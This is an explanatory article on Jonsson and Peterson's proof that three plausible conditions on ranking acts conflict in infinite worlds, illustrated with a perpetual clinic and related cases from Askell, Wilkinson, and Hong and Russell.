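# Jonsson and Peterson on consequentialism in infinite worlds

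## Why worlds with infinitely many people are hard to rank

Adam Jonsson, of Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, and Martin Peterson, then at Texas A&M University, published "Consequentialism in Infinite Worlds" in the philosophy journal *Analysis* in 2020. They prove that three individually plausible conditions on ranking acts and outcomes cannot all hold when a world contains infinitely many people. They offer no ranking of their own.

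Consequentialism is the family of moral theories that judge acts by the value of their outcomes. An outcome, or world, is a complete way things could go. For the proof, a world's description only needs to include who exists, when they exist and how well off each of them is.

### Infinite and undefined totals

Total utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, assigns each person a number for how well their life goes (their utility) and ranks worlds by the total, with larger totals being better. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, calls theories of this kind aggregative, including views that give extra weight to the worse off. With finitely many people, the method always yields an answer.

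Adding up people's utilities usually fails to rank worlds with infinitely many people. If everyone has utility 1, the total is infinite. If everyone has utility 2, the total is the same infinity. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, takes a similar case from Krister Segerberg, in which a firm that will exist forever must choose between a policy that earns 1 a year and one that earns a million a year. Both totals are infinite, so a board that compared only totals would have no reason to prefer the second policy.

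Finite differences also disappear, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total, or subtracting one, leaves the total unchanged. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics* that causing an atrocity would then have the same effect on the total as preventing one. He calls this threat "infinitarian paralysis". Using the average instead does not help, because a finite change spread over infinitely many people does not change the average either.

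Ranking is even harder when some people have negative welfare. Suppose a world has infinitely many people at +1 and infinitely many at −1. If we count them alternately, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. If we count two happy people for each unhappy one, it rises without limit, and if we do the reverse, it falls without limit. Each order counts everyone exactly once, but the results differ, so the world has no defined total, and we can't rank two such worlds by comparing their totals.

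Infinite worlds are a serious possibility. Askell explains that satellite data suggest the observable universe has zero curvature, which fits a universe of infinite extent, and that the leading theory of the universe's early expansion typically implies infinitely many regions that can support life.

### Comparing worlds location by location

Even without a total for each world, we can compare two worlds piece by piece. Philosophers call these pieces locations. A location is whatever contains the good and bad that a theory adds up, and could be a person or a point in time. Wilkinson requires only that locations all be of one type and be able to exist in more than one world, so that we can compare the same location across worlds.

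According to the Pareto principle, if two worlds have the same locations, and one is at least as good at every location and better at some, then it is the better world. This ranks a world where everyone has 2 above a world where the same people have 1. It also ranks the policies of Segerberg's firm if the locations are years.

The Pareto principle doesn't rank two worlds if each is better than the other somewhere. For example, Wilkinson describes a choice between saving one person from a painful death and saving five others, in an infinite world where nothing else depends on the choice.

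| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Save five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both totals are infinite, but subtracting the first row from the second leaves −1 for one person, +1 for five people, and 0 for everyone else. These differences add up to +4 in any order, so saving five gives the better world.

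Additivity is the general form of this reasoning. It compares worlds *a* and *b* with the same locations by the sum of V_a(l) − V_b(l) over all locations, where V_a(l) and V_b(l) are the values at location *l* in each world. If the sum is positive or grows without limit in every order of summation, *a* is better. If it is zero in every order, the worlds are equally good.

Whether order matters depends on the sum of the positive differences and the sum of the negative differences. If at least one of these sums is finite, every order gives the same result. If both sums are infinite, some orders make the running total rise without limit and others make it fall without limit, and Additivity does not apply.

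The principle has good support. According to Wilkinson, Lauwers and Vallentyne's *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004) shows that it follows from Pareto and two other principles, provided "at least as good as" is transitive. The first is that adding the same amounts to both worlds never changes their ranking. The second is that when both worlds have finite totals, the one with the larger total is better.

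These suffice because we can subtract *b* from both worlds and ask whether the world of differences is at least as good as a world of zeros. If the differences have a finite sum, the finite rule settles this. If the positive differences have an infinite sum and the negative ones a finite sum, we can keep just enough of the positive differences to outweigh the negative ones and set the rest to zero. This trimmed world is at least as good as the world of zeros by the finite rule, and the untrimmed world is better than the trimmed one by Pareto. Almost every proposal in the literature satisfies Additivity, though many go well beyond it.

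### Where order does the work

Now take two worlds that contain the same people, listed by when they live:

- World A: 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, …
- World B: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, …

World A looks better because two people out of every three have more in A, while the third has more in B. The differences are +1, +1, −1, repeated forever, so the running total (1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, ...) grows without limit.

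But infinitely many people do better in A (numbers 1, 2, 4, 5 and so on), and infinitely many do better in B (numbers 3, 6, 9 and so on). If we list two people from the second group for each one from the first, say 3, 6, 1, 9, 12, 2, the running total goes −1, −2, −1, −2, −3, −2 and continues downward. This order still includes everyone and leaves their lives unchanged. Additivity therefore does not rank A against B, and neither does Pareto.

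Averages depend on the order in the same way. When the listing is in order of time, the average approaches 5/3 in A and 4/3 in B. The second listing reverses these values.

So the impression that A is better depends on taking people in order of time. Although points in time arguably have a natural order, Askell argues that people do not, unless birth order matters morally in itself, which she finds quite implausible. Some rankings do use order in time, and whether they should is one of the main disputes about the result.

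### Times against people

Making times the locations would put the sums in an order, which might avoid the problem. The standard objection is that adding up by times and adding up by people can give opposite verdicts, as the philosopher James Cain showed in 1995. *Infinite Utility* (Jonsson 2021) gives a version called Ordeal, in which one person arrives in each period and lives for two periods, the first bad and the second good.

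| Period | Newcomer | Person who arrived one period earlier | Total for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | nobody yet | −2 |
| 2 | −8 | +4 | −4 |
| 3 | −32 | +16 | −16 |
| 4 | −128 | +64 | −64 |
| 5 | −512 | +256 | −256 |

Each life starts in the newcomer column and continues one row down and one column across. The first person has −2 and then +4, for a total of 2. The second has −8 and then +16, for a total of 8. The third life totals 32, and each later life is worth four times the one before. Every life is worth living, but every period is bad on balance, because each newcomer's suffering outweighs the happiness of the person a period older. By Pareto, Ordeal is therefore better than a world where everyone has 0 throughout if the locations are people, but worse if they are times.

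In a finite world, adding up value by life always gives the same total as adding it up by period. If only three people arrive in Ordeal and the third lives out their second period, the lives add up to 2 + 8 + 32 = 42. The periods also add up to 42 (−2 − 4 − 16 + 64), because the last period has a happy person and no newcomer. If people keep arriving forever, there is no last period to make the two sums agree.

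The problem in Ordeal can also arise when the numbers don't grow without bound. In Cain's own case, which Askell quotes, immortal people have fixed levels of happiness and suffering, and a sphere of suffering grows by a foot a year in an otherwise happy universe. At any moment, only finitely many people are inside the sphere and infinitely many are happy outside it, yet the sphere will eventually reach each person, who will then suffer forever.

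Askell also has a case in which no one is immortal and the population doesn't grow. Everyone who will ever live grows from a frozen egg that can be thawed at any time. If three eggs are thawed per generation, each person has a welfare of 1, for a total of 3 per generation. If only one is thawed, that person has a welfare of 2, which is also the generation's total. Thawing three is therefore better for every generation but worse for every person.

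A theory of infinite worlds therefore has to specify what counts as a location. Askell chooses people, as do most philosophers who have taken a side, while Wilkinson has argued for using positions in space and time.

The choice of people fits best with the first of Jonsson and Peterson's three conditions, that position in space and time makes no moral difference.

### Equally good or incomparable

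Ranking worlds A and B as equally good conflicts with Pareto. If order is irrelevant, they can still seem equally good, since each has infinitely many people at 2 and infinitely many at 1.

Two worlds are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. They are incomparable, in Askell's sense, if neither is at least as good as the other. If A and B are equally good, any improvement to B makes it better than A, but if they are incomparable, a small improvement to B may leave them incomparable.

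Suppose, then, that neither people's identities nor their positions matter. We can pair off the people who do better in A with the people who do better in B, because both groups are countably infinite. If each pair trades places, each world turns into the other. So any reason to rank A above B would also be a reason to rank B above A, and neither is better.

Raising the first person in B from 1 to 2 gives a world B+, which is better than B by Pareto. If A and B were equally good, B+ would also be better than A. But infinitely many people are still better off in A than in B+, and infinitely many are better off in B+, and the same trade works again with the first person left alone. So B+ is not better than A, which means A and B are not equally good but incomparable.

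One could avoid the conflict by giving up Pareto. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the conflict as one between dominance, the idea behind Pareto, and neutrality, on which reordering the values in a world never changes how good it is. Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero sided with neutrality, and Lauwers and Vallentyne defended a weak form of Pareto against them. Most writers on the subject have kept Pareto, understandably, because it is hard to see what adding up value could still mean if making some people better off without making anyone worse off did not make the world better.

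### Ranking acts

All of this concerns which of two worlds is better, but people choose between acts, and an act usually determines only how probable various worlds are. Wilkinson calls this spread of probabilities a lottery. When totals are finite, the usual method is to multiply each world's total by its probability and add the results to get the act's expected value. This method can't be used when the worlds have no totals.

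Even a complete ranking of the worlds involved may not be enough to rank the acts that could lead to them. In one of Wilkinson's cases, a safe act gives the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … for certain, while a risky act gives everyone 2 or everyone 0, with even odds. Pareto ranks the world where everyone gets 2 first, the safe stream second, and the world where everyone gets 0 last. But to rank the acts, we would want to know whether the possible gain from the risky act is bigger than the possible loss, and both are infinite.

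The problem arises even if we aren't sure that the world is infinite. As Tarsney and Wilkinson note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total of every option infinite or undefined.

A better act can turn out worse, as when a sensible operation kills a patient who would have recovered without it. But one would expect a better act to have at least some chance of a better outcome. In infinite worlds, "some chance" must be defined carefully, because an event can have probability 0 and still be possible. If a fair coin is tossed once for each of infinitely many people, any particular sequence of heads and tails has probability ½ × ½ × ½ and so on, which shrinks to 0, but some sequence will come up. We therefore have to assign probabilities to sets of worlds as well as to single ones.

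In an infinite series of coin tosses, the probability that heads stop after toss *n* is 0, because every later toss would have to land tails. Adding up these zeros for every *n* still gives 0, so the probability of getting only finitely many heads is 0. The same goes for tails, so with probability 1 the tosses produce infinitely many of each. This is also true of a coin with a 90% or 10% chance of landing heads.

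## What Jonsson and Peterson proved

Jonsson (2024), in *A statistical view of the infinite utility debate*, the abstract of a talk in Stockholm, states the three conditions in a sentence each. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Order does not matter: a person's position in space and time has no moral relevance.
2. A higher chance is better: other things equal, it is better to make a good outcome likely than to make it unlikely.
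3. Some chance of a better outcome: for one act to be better than another, it must have a nonzero probability of leading to a better outcome.

The condition on order is a form of impartiality, under which a patient who falls ill in March matters as much as one who falls ill in February. Askell describes a theory that breaks this condition by giving each later life a little less weight than the one before. The theory ranks the stream 2, 1, 2, 1, … above the stream 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, … at every discount rate. But both streams could contain the same people with the same welfare in a different order, so Askell considers the ranking inequitable.

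Almost every ordinary choice under uncertainty involves the condition on chances. For example, if two pills have the same price and side effects, a doctor should prescribe the one that is more likely to work.

The condition that a better act must have some chance of a better outcome ties the value of acts to the value of outcomes, which is the central idea of consequentialism. The condition is weak, since even a one-in-a-billion chance satisfies it, and it only rules out calling an act better when the probability that it turns out better is exactly 0.

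In finite worlds, total utilitarianism satisfies all three. A finite sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, and raising the probability of a good outcome raises the expected total. If one act has a higher expected total than another, there must be some chance that its actual total is higher, because if it were certain to do no better, its expected total could not be higher.

### The perpetual clinic

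The example that shows the conflict comes from the first version of *Infinite Utility* (2021), in which Jonsson credits the point to the 2020 article with Peterson. A clinic treats one patient a day, forever. It must choose between a strong treatment, which works with probability 0.9, and a weak one, which works with probability 0.1. Each day's result is independent of all the others.

If we write 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who does not, the results might begin like this:

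- Strong treatment: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- Weak treatment: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …

The strong treatment gives every patient a much higher chance of recovery, and nothing counts against it. So if a higher chance is better, using the strong treatment is the better act.

This step applies the condition on chances to each patient's recovery. The condition is harder to apply to the world as a whole. The strong treatment makes it certain that nine patients in ten recover in the long run, which has probability 0 under the weak treatment. But this share depends on the order in which we count the patients, so it can't make a world better if order does not matter.

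By the coin-tossing argument, each treatment leads with probability 1 to infinitely many recoveries and infinitely many failures. All other outcomes have a combined probability of 0, so we can ignore them when we compare outcomes.

Suppose we can show that, of two worlds like this, the one from the strong treatment is never better. Then the strong treatment has probability 0 of leading to a better outcome, so by the condition on outcomes it is not the better act. This contradicts what we concluded from the condition on chances.

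The proof therefore depends on showing that the strong treatment's world is not better. There are two ways to show this, only one of which keeps Pareto.

### Reordering a single world

The shorter way is to take the condition on order to mean that rearranging the values in a world never changes how good it is. We can match the first recovery under the strong treatment with the first under the weak one, the second with the second, and so on, and match the failures in the same way. Nobody is left over, because both worlds have infinitely many recoveries and infinitely many failures. The strong treatment's world is therefore a rearrangement of the weak treatment's world, so the two are equally good.

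If the two worlds contain different people, this reasoning also assumes that it makes no difference who lives which life. Together, these assumptions amount to neutrality, which conflicts with Pareto. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simple example:

- 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

If the same people appear in both worlds, the second person gains and nobody loses, so the second world is better by Pareto. But we can also get the second world by rearranging the values in the first. The third person's 1 goes to the second person, the fifth person's 1 goes to the third, the seventh person's goes to the fifth, and so on, while each 0 moves two places to the right. Every value still belongs to someone, and one more person has a 1.

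*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) cites a 1998 result by Lauwers that no ranking can satisfy Pareto and also remain unchanged under every infinite rearrangement. So anyone who wants to keep Pareto needs a different argument that the strong treatment's world is not better.

### Askell's four worlds

Jonsson applies Askell's Pareto-based argument to the clinic. Suppose the two treatments lead to entirely different patients. Let S be the outcome of the strong treatment and W the outcome of the weak one.

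We divide the people in S into three infinite groups. A1 contains everyone who recovers, while A2 and A3 each contain half of those who do not. We divide the people in W so that B1 and B2 each contain half of those who recover, and B3 contains everyone who does not.

We can also imagine two more worlds. S′ is exactly like S, except that the people from W live the lives in it. B1 have the lives that A1 have in S, B2 have those of A2, and B3 have those of A3. W′ is exactly like W, except that the people from S live the lives in it, with the groups matched in the same way.

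| World | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| W | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S′ | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W′ | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

W and S′ contain the same people, and W is better than S′ by Pareto because group B2 does better in W and nobody does worse. Likewise, W′ is better than S because group A2 does better in W′.

Suppose that S were at least as good as W. The pair S′ and W′ differs from the pair S and W only in who lives which life, so S′ would also be at least as good as W′. We would then have a circle:

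- S is at least as good as W.
- W is better than S′.
- S′ is at least as good as W′.
- W′ is better than S.

If "at least as good as" is transitive, then S being at least as good as W would make S better than itself. So S is not at least as good as W, and therefore not better than W, which is all the proof requires.

The argument also works in reverse if we divide the people who recover in S and those who do not recover in W. This shows that W is not at least as good as S, so the two worlds are incomparable. Askell proves this for any two worlds with separate, countable populations in which infinitely many people have some lower level of welfare, infinitely many have some higher level, and nobody's welfare falls outside that range. The two levels must be the same in both worlds, as they are in the clinic example.

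The argument does not depend on when people live, because Pareto, applied to people, depends only on how well off each person is in each world. Someone in group B1 might visit the clinic on day 7 in W and on day 9,000 in S′. As long as they recover in both, they count as equally well off in both.

Besides Pareto and transitivity, the argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the ranking of two worlds never depends on which particular individuals they contain. If we copy both worlds and replace the people in the same way in each, the copies must rank the same way as the originals. This is weaker than the claim that a world is always as good as a copy of itself with different people, which Askell rejects because it leads back to the conflict with Pareto.

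The other assumption is that worlds like S′ and W′ exist. Some philosophers think that a person's parents are essential to who they are, so Bill Clinton could not have been the father of his own father. On that view, some exchanges of lives are impossible. Askell replies that the worlds only need to be logically possible. She adds that it would be strange if two worlds became comparable just because the people in them had ancestors, unless ancestry mattered morally in itself.

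This completes the contradiction. The strong treatment gives every patient a better chance, but it has probability 0 of leading to a better outcome, whether the two outcomes are equally good or incomparable.

### Clinics that close

The result is surprising partly because clinics that eventually close behave differently. Suppose one clinic uses the strong treatment and another uses the weak one, with equally many patients and independent results. With one patient each, the strong treatment does better if it works and the weak one fails, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The results are equal with probability 0.18, and the strong treatment does worse with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

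| Patients at each clinic | Strong treatment cures more | Same number | Strong treatment cures fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9477 | 0.0486 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.98415 | 0.01458 | 0.00127 |
| 10 | 0.999993 | 0.000006 | 0.0000007 |

As the number of patients grows, the probability that the strong treatment does better approaches 1. It would almost certainly do better in a clinic that operated for a trillion years and then closed. But if the clinics never close, the probability that it leads to a better world is 0.

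The jump occurs because "better" stops meaning "more recoveries". With infinitely many recoveries under each treatment, the ranking has to rest on something else.

Time is the most obvious order to consider. The strong treatment's lead grows by an average of 0.8 recoveries a day, and with probability 1 it eventually stays ahead forever. So if the order of days counted, the strong treatment would lead to a better world with probability 1. Under the condition on order, that probability is 0.

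### When the same patients come either way

So far, the results under one treatment have been independent of the results under the other. We can vary the example to check how much the proof depends on this independence. This reasoning doesn't come from the published discussion.

Suppose the same patients would come to the clinic whichever treatment it used, and that the strong treatment would cure everyone the weak one would. For instance, each patient's illness might have a severity between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The weak treatment cures illnesses with a severity below 0.1, and the strong treatment cures those below 0.9.

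Each patient still has a 0.1 or 0.9 chance of recovery, and the results on different days are still independent. But now nobody does worse with the strong treatment, and with probability 1 infinitely many people do better. By Pareto, the strong treatment leads to a better world with probability 1, so the contradiction disappears.

The difference lies in how many patients would recover with the weak treatment but not with the strong one. If we call the probability of being such a patient *q*, the chances of 0.9 and 0.1 determine everything else:

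| What would happen to a patient | Probability | Linked results (*q* = 0) | Independent results (*q* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the strong treatment | 0.8 + *q* | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Recovers only with the weak treatment | *q* | 0 | 0.01 |
| Recovers with either | 0.1 − *q* | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Recovers with neither | 0.1 − *q* | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If *q* is 0, the strong treatment is better by Pareto. But if *q* is one in a million for every patient, and results are independent across patients, then with probability 1 infinitely many people do better with the weak treatment and infinitely many do better with the strong one, so Pareto no longer applies. We can then pair off the two groups and have them trade places, as with worlds A and B earlier, so neither outcome is better.

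It seems strange that so much depends on *q*. A medical trial could not normally measure *q*, since each patient receives only one treatment, and a doctor choosing between the treatments would have no reason to ask about it. The strong treatment looks equally preferable at every value of *q*.

Having infinitely many patients is not enough to cause the problem either. Askell describes a choice between two acts, exactly one of which will make a given infinite group of people happy. The probability is 0.9 that it is the first act and 0.1 that it is the second. A single uncertain fact determines the outcome for everyone, so the first act leads to a better world than the second with probability 0.9, and the three conditions agree.

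Linking the results does not help if the patients are different people. Suppose whether a treatment works depends on the weather, and the strong treatment would work on every day the weak one would, so it does at least as well every day. But if the patient on day 10,000 would be a different person under each treatment, the Pareto principle does not apply, and Askell's four-world argument still works.

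The proof also works without independence or different patients, but only if the condition on order is strong enough to override Pareto. Even in the linked case, infinitely many patients recover and infinitely many do not in each world. Someone who thinks every rearrangement leaves a world equally good must therefore say the strong treatment's world is no better, although it is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody.

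In practice, we should expect the patients to differ depending on which treatment is chosen. Jonsson draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a choice between social policies eventually changes who is born, because it changes when people conceive children and with whom. Hilary Greaves has argued that even helping someone across the street has this effect. A choice of treatment decides who recovers and goes on to have a family, so it would surely change who is born too.

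The patients of the first few decades might still be mostly the same people under either treatment. But Askell extends her result to worlds that share some of their people, though in some cases this takes a longer circle of worlds. A limited overlap is therefore not enough to restore the ranking.

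## Which of the three conditions to give up

Consequentialists who accept the proof have to give up at least one of the three conditions. There is little published debate about which. Jonsson discusses the 2020 article in later work, and *Population ethics in an infinite universe* (Pivato 2023) lists it in a footnote with dozens of other works on infinite populations. But philosophers and economists have written a lot about the conditions separately, and much of it applies to the clinic.

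### Adding up in order of time

Economists who study infinite futures usually add up welfare in order of time, which means giving up the condition on order. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, do this with a discount factor δ, a number slightly below 1. The first generation's welfare counts in full, the second's is multiplied by δ, the third's by δ², and so on. Any fixed δ favours earlier generations, so they let δ approach 1 and see where the comparison ends up. A stream *u* is at least as good as a stream *v* if

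lim inf (δ → 1) of Σ δ^(t−1) (u_t − v_t) ≥ 0.

The "lim inf" is the ordinary limit when there is one, and the lowest value the sum keeps coming back to when there isn't.

In the clinic, the strong treatment's expected lead is 0.8 recoveries a day. The discounted sum of this lead is 0.8 + 0.8δ + 0.8δ² + …, which equals 0.8/(1 − δ). The sum is 8 when δ is 0.9, 80 when δ is 0.99 and 800 when δ is 0.999, and it grows without bound as δ approaches 1.

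Jonsson and Voorneveld define the rule for streams without risk, but we can also apply it to the clinic's actual results. With probability 1, the discounted sum of the daily differences grows without bound there too, so the strong treatment leads to a better world and the conflict disappears.

The rule is impartial in the sense that swapping the welfare of any two generations never changes a ranking, but rearranging infinitely many generations can change one. For example, the streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … differ by 1, −1, 1, −1, …, which has a discounted sum of 1/(1 + δ). This sum approaches ½ as δ approaches 1, so the first stream is better under the rule.

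Jonsson and Voorneveld defend this ranking with a principle about delay. The second stream is the first one postponed by a generation, with a 0 put in front. By their principle, inserting the stream's average, here ½, would exactly make up for the delay, so inserting 0 leaves society ½ short. They combine this principle with Pareto and the requirement that adding the same stream to both sides never changes a ranking. They prove that these three conditions together lead to their rule, at least when the differences between two streams have a finite sum or eventually repeat. The rule can't compare every pair of streams, but a forum post, *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, reports a later result by Jonsson that it can compare any two that arise from a Markov decision process (a standard model of repeated choice) with finitely many options at each step.

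The drawback is easiest to see if both streams contain the same people. Suppose the first person trades birth dates with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, while everyone keeps the same welfare. This turns 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the world gets worse, although every life is as good as before. Birth dates therefore decide which world is better when nothing else differs, even though a defender could fairly say that nobody counts for less because of when they live, and that time only provides an order for the addition.

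Space can also provide an order. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* describes expansionism as adding up local value in a particular order and comparing the running totals. The version that uses space and time adds up the value inside a growing region. As the region takes in more of the clinic's days, the strong treatment's lead keeps growing. But as Wilkinson notes in *Infinite aggregation* (2020), Pareto over regions conflicts with Pareto over people, just as Pareto over times does in Ordeal.

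Pivato also uses expanding regions, but compares average rather than total welfare. The clinic's averages approach 0.9 and 0.1, so the strong treatment again does better. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … both average ½, so this method avoids ranking them by birth dates alone. But curing a million extra patients would not change the average either, so the method gives up Pareto as well as the condition on order.

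### The person born at time t

Jonsson tries to keep an order while avoiding the problem in Ordeal. Jonsson proposes using people at times as locations, meaning "the person born at time t", whoever that is. Similarly, "the patient on day 10,000" refers to someone under either treatment, even if it would be a different person.

The argument for this starts from Parfit's No Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference that a choice affects who will exist. If the choice had no such effect, the same person would be born at time t in both worlds, so we should rank the worlds as if that were the case.

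Everyone in Ordeal has a good life, so the person born at each time does too, and Pareto ranks Ordeal above a world of zeros. People identified by their time of birth also have a natural order, because "the person born at time t" could not have been born at any other time, though a particular person perhaps could have. We can therefore apply the limit-discounting rule to whole lives.

For some versions of the clinic, we don't need the order. If the strong treatment works on every day the weak one would, Pareto over people at times is enough to rank the outcomes, even if the patients are different people. If the results are independent, each treatment does better than the other on infinitely many days, and we need the order as well.

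The main objection is that this view can rank a world higher even though it is worse for actual people. Jonsson presents it using Freezer, a version of Askell's frozen eggs in which an island has room for one person at a time. In the first state of the island, every second period is good, with welfare 2, and the others have welfare 1. In the second state, only every fourth period is good. The person born at each time does at least as well in the first state, and sometimes better, so this view ranks that state higher. But the second state also has infinitely many good periods, so we can thaw the eggs in an order that gives a good period to everyone who would have had one in the first state, and to one more person. The second state is better for that person and worse for nobody.

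Jonsson replies that Pareto over people has an odd implication of its own. Suppose we keep the island in the first state and change only the order in which we thaw the eggs:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Original order | egg 1 | egg 2 | egg 3 | egg 4 | egg 5 | egg 6 | egg 7 | egg 8 |
| New order | egg 3 | egg 1 | egg 5 | egg 2 | egg 7 | egg 4 | egg 9 | egg 6 |

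Egg 1 moves from a bad period to a good one, and everyone else's welfare stays the same. By Pareto over people, the new order makes the world better, although conditions on the island haven't changed. Jonsson concludes that those who reject people-at-times because they think order shouldn't matter end up caring about order themselves.

This reply is not very convincing. On the person-centred view, the order of thawing matters only because it gives someone a better life. Most people would think that a good reason to care about the order, but a view centred on people at times would require us to ignore it.

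The proposal is also incomplete because it assumes that one person is born at each of a fixed series of times. Jonsson acknowledges that it would need a more flexible definition to handle births that come a second earlier in one world than in another.

### Judging acts by each person's prospects

Another option is to keep the condition on order and deny that a better act needs some chance of a better outcome. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and Chris Meacham support a rule of this kind, and Bostrom describes one. Wilkinson calls it Local Expectations. We calculate the expected value at each location under each act and compare the results as if they were worlds, without ranking the outcomes first.

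Each of the clinic's patients has an expected value of 0.9 under the strong treatment and 0.1 under the weak one, so the strong treatment is better if the same patients come either way.

The rule is less helpful if the two treatments would have different patients. Arntzenius's version covers such cases by assigning a value to people who never exist. Suppose that value is 0 and we know who would come under each treatment. Choosing the strong treatment then gives each of its patients an expected gain of 0.9, and each person who would have come for the weak one an expected loss of 0.1. The total gain and total loss are both infinite, so Additivity gives no answer.

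Wilkinson's main objection is a case called Egregious Energy. Humanity can adopt a new energy source that will bring large benefits for a while but cause pollution forever. If we leave it alone, everyone gets 0. If we adopt it, the outcome depends on how long it takes to start working:

| Outcome | Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | Later people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
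| World 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | harm continues |
| World 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | harm continues |
| World 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | harm continues |
| World 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | harm continues |
| Expected value per person | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | always above 0 |

The pattern continues through infinitely many possible worlds. Persons 2 and 3, for example, each have an expected value of ½ × (−½) + ¼ × 2 = ¼. Everyone's expected value is positive, so by Local Expectations we should adopt the energy source.

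But every possible outcome is worse than leaving it alone. In World 1, person 1 gains 2. Persons 2 and 3 together lose 1, the next four people together lose 1, the next eight together lose 1, and so on forever. The total benefit is finite and the total harm is infinite, whatever order we add them in. The same is true of every other world in the table.

Wilkinson adds that the rule's ranking can change when we replace outcomes with equally good ones. In World 1, we can cancel person 1's gain of 2 against the losses of the next six people, which also add up to 2. Additivity implies that the new world is as good as the old one. If we do something similar in every world, nobody has a positive expected value any more, and adopting the energy source becomes the worse act.

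Wilkinson instead chooses a baseline world, adds up each outcome's differences from it, and takes the expected value of those sums. This gives 0 for leaving the energy source alone and minus infinity for adopting it. However, the calculation covers only worlds with a positive probability, and in the clinic each individual world has probability 0, so it can't rank the treatments as it stands.

The problem goes beyond Local Expectations. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) prove that four principles are inconsistent when there are infinitely many people and possible outcomes. Ex Ante Pareto is the principle that an act is at least as good overall if it is at least as good for each person, given the risks. Statewise Dominance is the principle that an act is better if it is sure to turn out better. The other two are weak principles about trade-offs. One is that large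 enough benefits to some people can make up for losses to others. The other is that a chance of something good can make up for losing an equal or smaller chance of something else.

One of their examples involves two infinite teams, each divided into groups of 2, 16, 512 and so on. In the first game, a coin toss chooses a team, and we then toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, everyone in the chosen team's group *n* gets a cake. In the second game, group *n* of both teams gets cake if the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1. Either way, each person in group *n* has a probability of 1/2^(n+1) of getting a cake. But the first game always produces more cakes:

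| First heads on toss | Cakes in the first game | Cakes in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

The games are equally good for every person, yet the first is sure to turn out better. Only finitely many people get cake in each outcome, so the order we count them in doesn't matter. The limit-discounting rule therefore avoids the contradiction in the clinic case but not this one.

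Giving people fixed weights that add up to a finite number avoids both, provided there is a limit to how well off anyone can be. Every act then has a finite expected total. But some people must count for far less than others, which Hong and Russell consider wildly unfair. In *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality*, Nebel similarly concludes that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others.

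### When neither outcome is better

Egregious Energy is a much worse case than the clinic because adopting the energy source is certain to make the world worse, while the strong treatment has probability 0 of leading to a better or worse world. We can therefore call the strong treatment better without accepting Local Expectations in every case.

If the outcomes are incomparable, there is also an independent reason to doubt that a better act needs some chance of a better outcome. Take worlds A (2, 2, 1, …) and B (1, 1, 2, …) from earlier, which are incomparable and remain so if we make one person in either of them slightly better off. Let A+ and B+ be the improved versions, and suppose a fair coin determines what two acts lead to:

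| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened act | A+ | B+ |
| Plain act | B | A |

However the coin lands, the sweetened act does not lead to a better world than the plain act would have. But it offers even odds of A+ and B+, while the plain act offers even odds of A and B, so it seems clearly better. This is a case of "opaque sweetening". In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) defends stochastic dominance, the principle that we should prefer a given chance of something better to the same chance of something worse. This principle requires us to choose the sweetened act.

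Hong and Russell note, citing the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, that incomparability conflicts with two principles taken together. The first is that acts with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good. The second is that one act is not better than another if its outcome is no better in any state, which is close to Jonsson and Peterson's condition on outcomes. The conflict appears when heads and tails are swapped for the plain act. Its probabilities stay the same, but the sweetened act now gives A+ where the plain act gives A, and B+ where the plain act gives B, so the sweetened act is sure to turn out better.

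They don't discuss the clinic, but a similar argument works there if the same patients come either way. When the strong treatment would cure every patient the weak one would, it is better by all three conditions. Making the results independent of each other doesn't change either treatment's probability of leading to any given set of worlds. So if only those probabilities matter, the strong treatment is still better, even though it no longer has any chance of leading to a better world. This would also explain why a doctor has no reason to ask how many patients only the weak treatment would cure.

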